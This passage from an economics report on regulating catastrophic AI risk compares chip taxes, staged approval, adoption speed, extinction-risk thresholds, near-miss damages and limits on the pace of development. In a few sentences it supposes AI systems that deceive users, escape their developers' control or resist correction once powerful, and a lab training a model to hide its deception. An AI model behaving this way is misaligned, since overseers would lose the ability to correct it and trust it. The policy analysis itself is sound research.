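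A tax on the chips themselves would avoid this problem. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has suggested taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and spending the revenue on safety research. As Gilson (2026) reports, Jones starts from the $10 million that American agencies generally use as the value of a life, which makes avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per person in the United States. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, its timing and how much spending would reduce it. The best level of spending averaged slightly over 8 per cent of GDP, but in about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending did nothing to reduce it. Jones concludes that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion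 a year.

This estimate is of how much to spend on safety, not how high to set the tax per chip. Suppose labs would buy 1,000 chips without a tax, and 10 fewer for each percentage point of tax. They would buy 800 chips at a tax of 20 per cent and 200 at 80 per cent, and both taxes would raise 160 times the pre-tax price of a chip. A government that cared only about revenue would have no reason to prefer the higher rate, but one that wanted to slow development would.

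Irwin and colleagues object to taxing computation because a more efficient model would be taxed less while replacing just as much human work. The same objection applies when the tax is meant to reduce danger. If engineers halve the computation needed to train a dangerous model, they also halve the tax on training it, though the model is just as dangerous.

Faivre and Cen consider a tax on unusually high profits to address the catastrophic risks of large models, but acknowledge that it would not price the risk at the margin. If a lab earns 100 by rushing and 80 by being careful, a 30 per cent profit tax leaves it with 70 or 56, so it still rushes. The tax could pay for inspectors, who might stop the lab from rushing. Faivre and Cen also doubt that governments should tax discrimination or invasions of privacy, since setting a price would imply that a company may do as much of either as it can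 afford.

*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models people who hand their reasoning over to AI and gradually lose the ability to check it. Each person's use raises the output that employers expect from everyone else, so others rely on AI more. Meng recommends a tax on AI use that rises with society's dependence on it, much like a tax tied to the condition of a lake. But a lake's phosphorus can be measured, whereas in Meng's model lost skills become visible only when the AI fails.

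### When a developer is more optimistic than the regulator

All these taxes depend on a developer making the right choice when it faces the right charge. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) show why the developer may still choose wrongly even when the state measures harm perfectly.

Their model has one developer with a finished AI product. Each user benefits from it, but its use may also harm everyone else, for example by spreading false information. Nobody knows at first how great this harm is. In the first period the developer can sell to everyone or only to a group of test users, and a larger test group is more likely to reveal the harm. In the second period the developer either sells to everyone or withdraws the product.

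Left alone, the developer considers only the harm it suffers itself. Suppose there are 99 households and the developer, and the product is worth 60 to each user. From society's point of view, the developer should release it only if each user is expected to do no more than 0.6 of harm to each of these 100 parties. The developer will release it unless the expected harm to each party exceeds 60 per user.

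A tax equal to the actual harm to others corrects this if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. Suppose they disagree about a release that would earn 60 in total and do harm of either 200 or nothing. The regulator thinks the two are equally likely, so the expected harm is 100 and the product should stay off the market for now. The developer puts the chance of harm at 10 per cent, so it expects to pay 20 in tax and releases the product. The tax will equal the harm whatever happens, but it does not deter the developer, because the developer thinks harm is unlikely.

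The regulator could charge 100 in advance, based on its own estimate. That would prevent an immediate release, but the developer must still decide how many people to include in a test. An optimistic developer expects good news, so it values testing more. To correct for this, the tax would have to depend on how optimistic the developer is, which the regulator cannot observe. The regulator could not rely on asking, because developers would pay less tax if they pretended to be worried.

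In an example from one version of the model, a test on n people reveals whether a product is safe with probability √(n/10,000). If the product proves safe, releasing it is worth 20,000 to society and to the developer. An ordinary corrective tax is already in place, so each test user costs the developer 1, which equals the expected net cost to society. The regulator thinks there is an even chance that the product is safe, so the best test has 2,500 users.

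| Developer's estimate of the chance that the product is safe | Test users under the ordinary tax | With an extra charge of 0.4 per user | With a cap of 2,500 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 1,276 | 2,500 |
| 70% | 4,900 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 90% | 8,100 | 4,133 | 2,500 |

The extra charge is right only for the middle developer. It makes the most cautious developer test too little and still lets the most optimistic one test too much. A cap works for all three because each wants at least 2,500 users, and the regulator does not need to know how many more.

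Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend regulating in two stages. The regulator first approves full release or limits the developer to a test of a certain size. After seeing the test results, it approves the product or orders its withdrawal. In their model, this achieves the best possible outcome even when a developer's liability cannot exceed its revenue. A tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer who departed from the right test size would achieve the same outcome, so their result is an argument against taxing at a constant rate per user, not against all taxes.

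Financial regulators already work in a similar way. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 other regulators have followed. Governments have also confined self-driving cars to particular areas before allowing wider use.

The result depends on the test being safe. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that withdrawing the product ends its harm, which would not be true if a test user copied the model's weights or used it to design a virus. They also assume that society's view of the risk is correct, and they include only one developer, so waiting for the results doesn't put it behind a rival. Their regulator controls sales, so a lab that used a new model to build the next one before selling it would escape the test.

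### Whether society learns by waiting or by using

Regulators must also decide how quickly to let a new technology spread after the first tests. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that makes many industries more productive but may prove disastrous. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe. Industries that adopt it may be unable to give it up, so the damage is greater if many have adopted it before the danger appears.

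The best policy in their model is to adopt slowly at first and then faster as confidence grows. If the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that improves more quickly should be adopted more slowly, because more is at stake while the danger remains unknown. Unregulated firms adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax helps but is generally not enough, because industries differ in how much damage they could do. A regulator might allow the technology in film editing years before allowing it in power stations.

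Joshua Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2024. As Guerreiro and colleagues summarise his argument, if people learn about AI's social costs by using it, faster adoption may be justified as long as they can reverse it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, the information comes with time, so a society can hold back and still learn, which it cannot do in Gans's.

Both are probably right, but about different harms. Finding out how chatbots affect schoolchildren requires letting some children use them, and a school can stop using them. Learning from experience would be too dangerous if the harm is a model escaping its developers' control, but more time gives researchers a chance to study how that might happen.

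### When the best choice is not to build

These models assume that society will eventually want the technology if it proves safe enough. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how safe it would have to be. They consider transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, and assume that it takes over society's main decisions. In their model, humanity dies out if the AI's goals don't match people's. If the goals do match, the economy grows by up to 40 per cent a year, compared with 1.75 per cent without transformative AI.

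A planner who cares about everyone compares the two futures. The answer depends mainly on risk aversion, which here determines how quickly extra wealth loses its value. These are the results when AI would bring growth of 30 per cent and the planner discounts the future at 3 per cent a year:

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
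| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic. At that value, the planner would accept an AI certain to end humanity only if extinction came at least 196 years later. If the risk of extinction kept rising as people grew richer, the planner would never build the AI.

Not building AI is a corner solution, meaning that the best amount of the activity is zero, and small improvements in safety do not lead to it. If a future with safe AI is worth 100, then with risk aversion at 1.5 a future without AI is worth 99.72. Building AI with a 10 per cent risk of extinction is worth 90. Safety research that halves the risk raises this to 95, and research that cuts it to 1 per cent raises it to 99. Each step is a large gain, and a regulator who compared each year with the last would see steady progress. But until the risk falls below 0.28 per cent, not building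 is still the planner's better choice. A tax can achieve that outcome only if it is high enough to stop every developer, which makes it a ban.

The figure of 0.28 per cent is less reliable than it looks, because it depends heavily on the starting level of consumption. When risk aversion is above 1, the model puts a ceiling on how good life can get, however rich people become. The published results imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 times subsistence, the level at which the model gives life no value. People are then already within half a per cent of the ceiling, so AI can improve their lives very little. If they started at 100 times subsistence, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 6 per cent, which is more than twenty times as high but still below many estimates of the danger.

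At the other extreme, with risk aversion at 0.7 and a discount rate of 0.2 per cent, the model breaks down because the future has infinite value even without AI. The planner then rejects any AI that would certainly end humanity on some date, however distant. The infinities come from the assumptions, as in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and this holds under much larger errors in these choices than their threshold does. With risk aversion at 1, the planner would accept a 45 per cent risk if there were no way to reduce it. Even then, people would give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction, and about 25 per cent to remove a 1 per cent immediate risk and a further 1 per cent risk fifty years later.

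### Damages for near misses

Ordinary liability cannot deter a catastrophe that would cost more than the developer owns. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident that reveals the same danger, such as an AI system deceiving its users and causing a modest financial loss. These damages go beyond compensating the victim, and would reflect the catastrophe that the developer had risked.

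Take again a project with a 1 in 10,000 risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $10 billion. If the chance of a revealing near miss is m, the lab behind the project faces the right incentive when

damages for a near miss = $10 billion / m.

| Chance of a near miss | Damages needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $20 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion |
| 2% | $500 billion |
| 1% | $1 trillion |

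A lab worth $500 billion could pay the first three awards but not the last. The method therefore works only if near misses are at least 200 times as common as the catastrophe. That seems plausible if the danger comes from everyday faults, but less so if it comes from a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction.

Near-miss damages have an advantage over a tax because the regulator need not know beforehand which precautions work. A lab that finds a better one will have fewer accidents and pay less. But the lab may also find a way to prevent the accidents without reducing the danger. If it trained its model to hide deception from users, its near misses and expected damages might fall by half while the risk of catastrophe stayed the same or rose. Weil would therefore award more where preventing the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe,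 though a court would find that difficult to judge.

American law is another obstacle. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, a condition that Weil would relax. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss cost its victims $10 million, the ruling would limit punitive damages to roughly $90 million, about a thousandth of the $100 billion in the table's second row.

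Optimism also remains a problem, because a developer who thinks near misses are unlikely will not expect to pay for them, just as the developer in the earlier example did not expect to pay for harm. Weil would also require liability insurance, which could help because the premium would depend on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of the developer's. An insurer could cover near misses even though it could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

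### Limits on pace

Taxes and liability leave each developer free to decide how fast to develop AI. A government could instead limit the pace directly. For example, it might block training runs it considered too risky, and make a lab with a much stronger new model wait 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

The wait would fill a gap in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's scheme by covering a lab's own use of a model as well as sales. It would also restrain labs more as they sped up. If a new generation takes 180 days to develop, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 270 days and slows progress by a third. If AI cut development to 30 days, the same wait would make the cycle 120 days and slow progress by three-quarters. A fixed tax would not restrain faster labs more, because they would expect a larger prize and could more easily afford to pay.

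The rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as "much stronger". Suppose it applied to any model at least 20 per cent better than the one before. A lab could build four successive models, each 10 per cent better than the last, and end up 46 per cent above its starting point without ever waiting. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait.

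Whether 90 days is long enough depends on how fast AI is improving. If progress became seven times as fast, a 90-day wait would span as much progress as 630 days did before, and a law that took a year to pass would come after as much progress as seven years used to bring. A regulator who revised a tax once a year, as Baumol and Oates's river authority might, would always be using an outdated estimate of the risk. Rules that take effect automatically, such as a wait that begins when a model passes a test, would work better than rates that officials must keep revising.

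Critics could object that such limits are regulatory capture, meaning that the rules end up serving the companies they regulate. The objection has some merit if the rules also require costly paperwork. A compulsory risk assessment costing $20 million would barely affect a lab with revenue of $20 billion, but it might ruin a new company with revenue of $30 million. Exempting smaller developers would reduce the larger lab's advantage. The objection applies less to the wait, which would fall on whichever lab had just built a much stronger model and give its rivals time to catch up.

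Taxes are also open to capture. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies have the money and expertise to win exemptions, while the people a tax would help are numerous and poorly organised. Guerreiro and colleagues list capture among the risks of their own approval scheme.

### When a rule binds only some competitors

A limit on pace can fail if it applies to only some labs. Suppose two labs each need 180 days to develop a generation of AI, and one is 180 days ahead. If only the leader must wait 90 days before each generation, its rival will draw level after two generations and then pull ahead. From then on, the most advanced AI will improve as fast as it would have without the limit, and the regulator will be unable to inspect the leading lab. The initial slowdown will have given people some extra time, but whether it was worthwhile depends on how they used that time and how careful the rival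 is.

A tax on training or chips has a similar weakness, since a lab can move its data centres to a country without the tax. A tax on sales is harder to escape because customers do not move so easily, so Irwin and colleagues would collect the token tax where people use AI. They accept that a small country might have to give way if the United States or China objected. The United States has already threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. They suggest a group of countries act together.

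Governments could also extend a limit on pace abroad by banning the sale in their markets of any model whose developer had ignored the limit, wherever it trained the model. A foreign lab that would gain 15 by ignoring the limit but lose sales worth 20 would comply. The threat is weaker against a lab that expects to win a prize much larger than its present sales, and it has no effect on a military programme that has no customers.

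Labs or countries might also agree to limits that take effect only once their rivals have accepted them too. A promise of this kind removes the main danger of caution in the assurance game, which is to be cautious alone. Suppose two developers will both rush unless an agreement comes into force, and that it comes into force only if both sign. With the payoffs from the two games between firms earlier in the report, each developer gets:

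| | Assurance game: rival signs | Assurance game: rival refuses | Prisoner's dilemma: rival signs | Prisoner's dilemma: rival refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Refuse | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In both games, signing can only help, because a developer can still rush if its rival refuses to sign. In the assurance game, the agreement changes which equilibrium the developers reach, but not their payoffs from caution or rushing. It needs no penalties there, because once both have signed, breaking it would lower a developer's payoff from 4 to 3.

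In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer who signed the agreement and then secretly rushed would get 4 instead of 3, so the expected penalty for rushing must be more than 1 to deter it. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty itself would have to exceed 2.

The chance of detection depends on the tools inspectors have. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find companies that run AI without paying the token tax, and the same register could help inspectors find a forbidden training run. They would have to work quickly, because if progress were seven times as fast as before, a lab that cheated for three months between inspections would make as much progress as it once could have in nearly two years.

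With more than two developers, the agreement must also specify how many must sign before it binds anyone. If it requires all of them, a single refusal leaves everyone racing. If it requires only most of them, a strong developer can stay out and overtake the rest, unless the members can shut it out of markets it is unwilling to lose.
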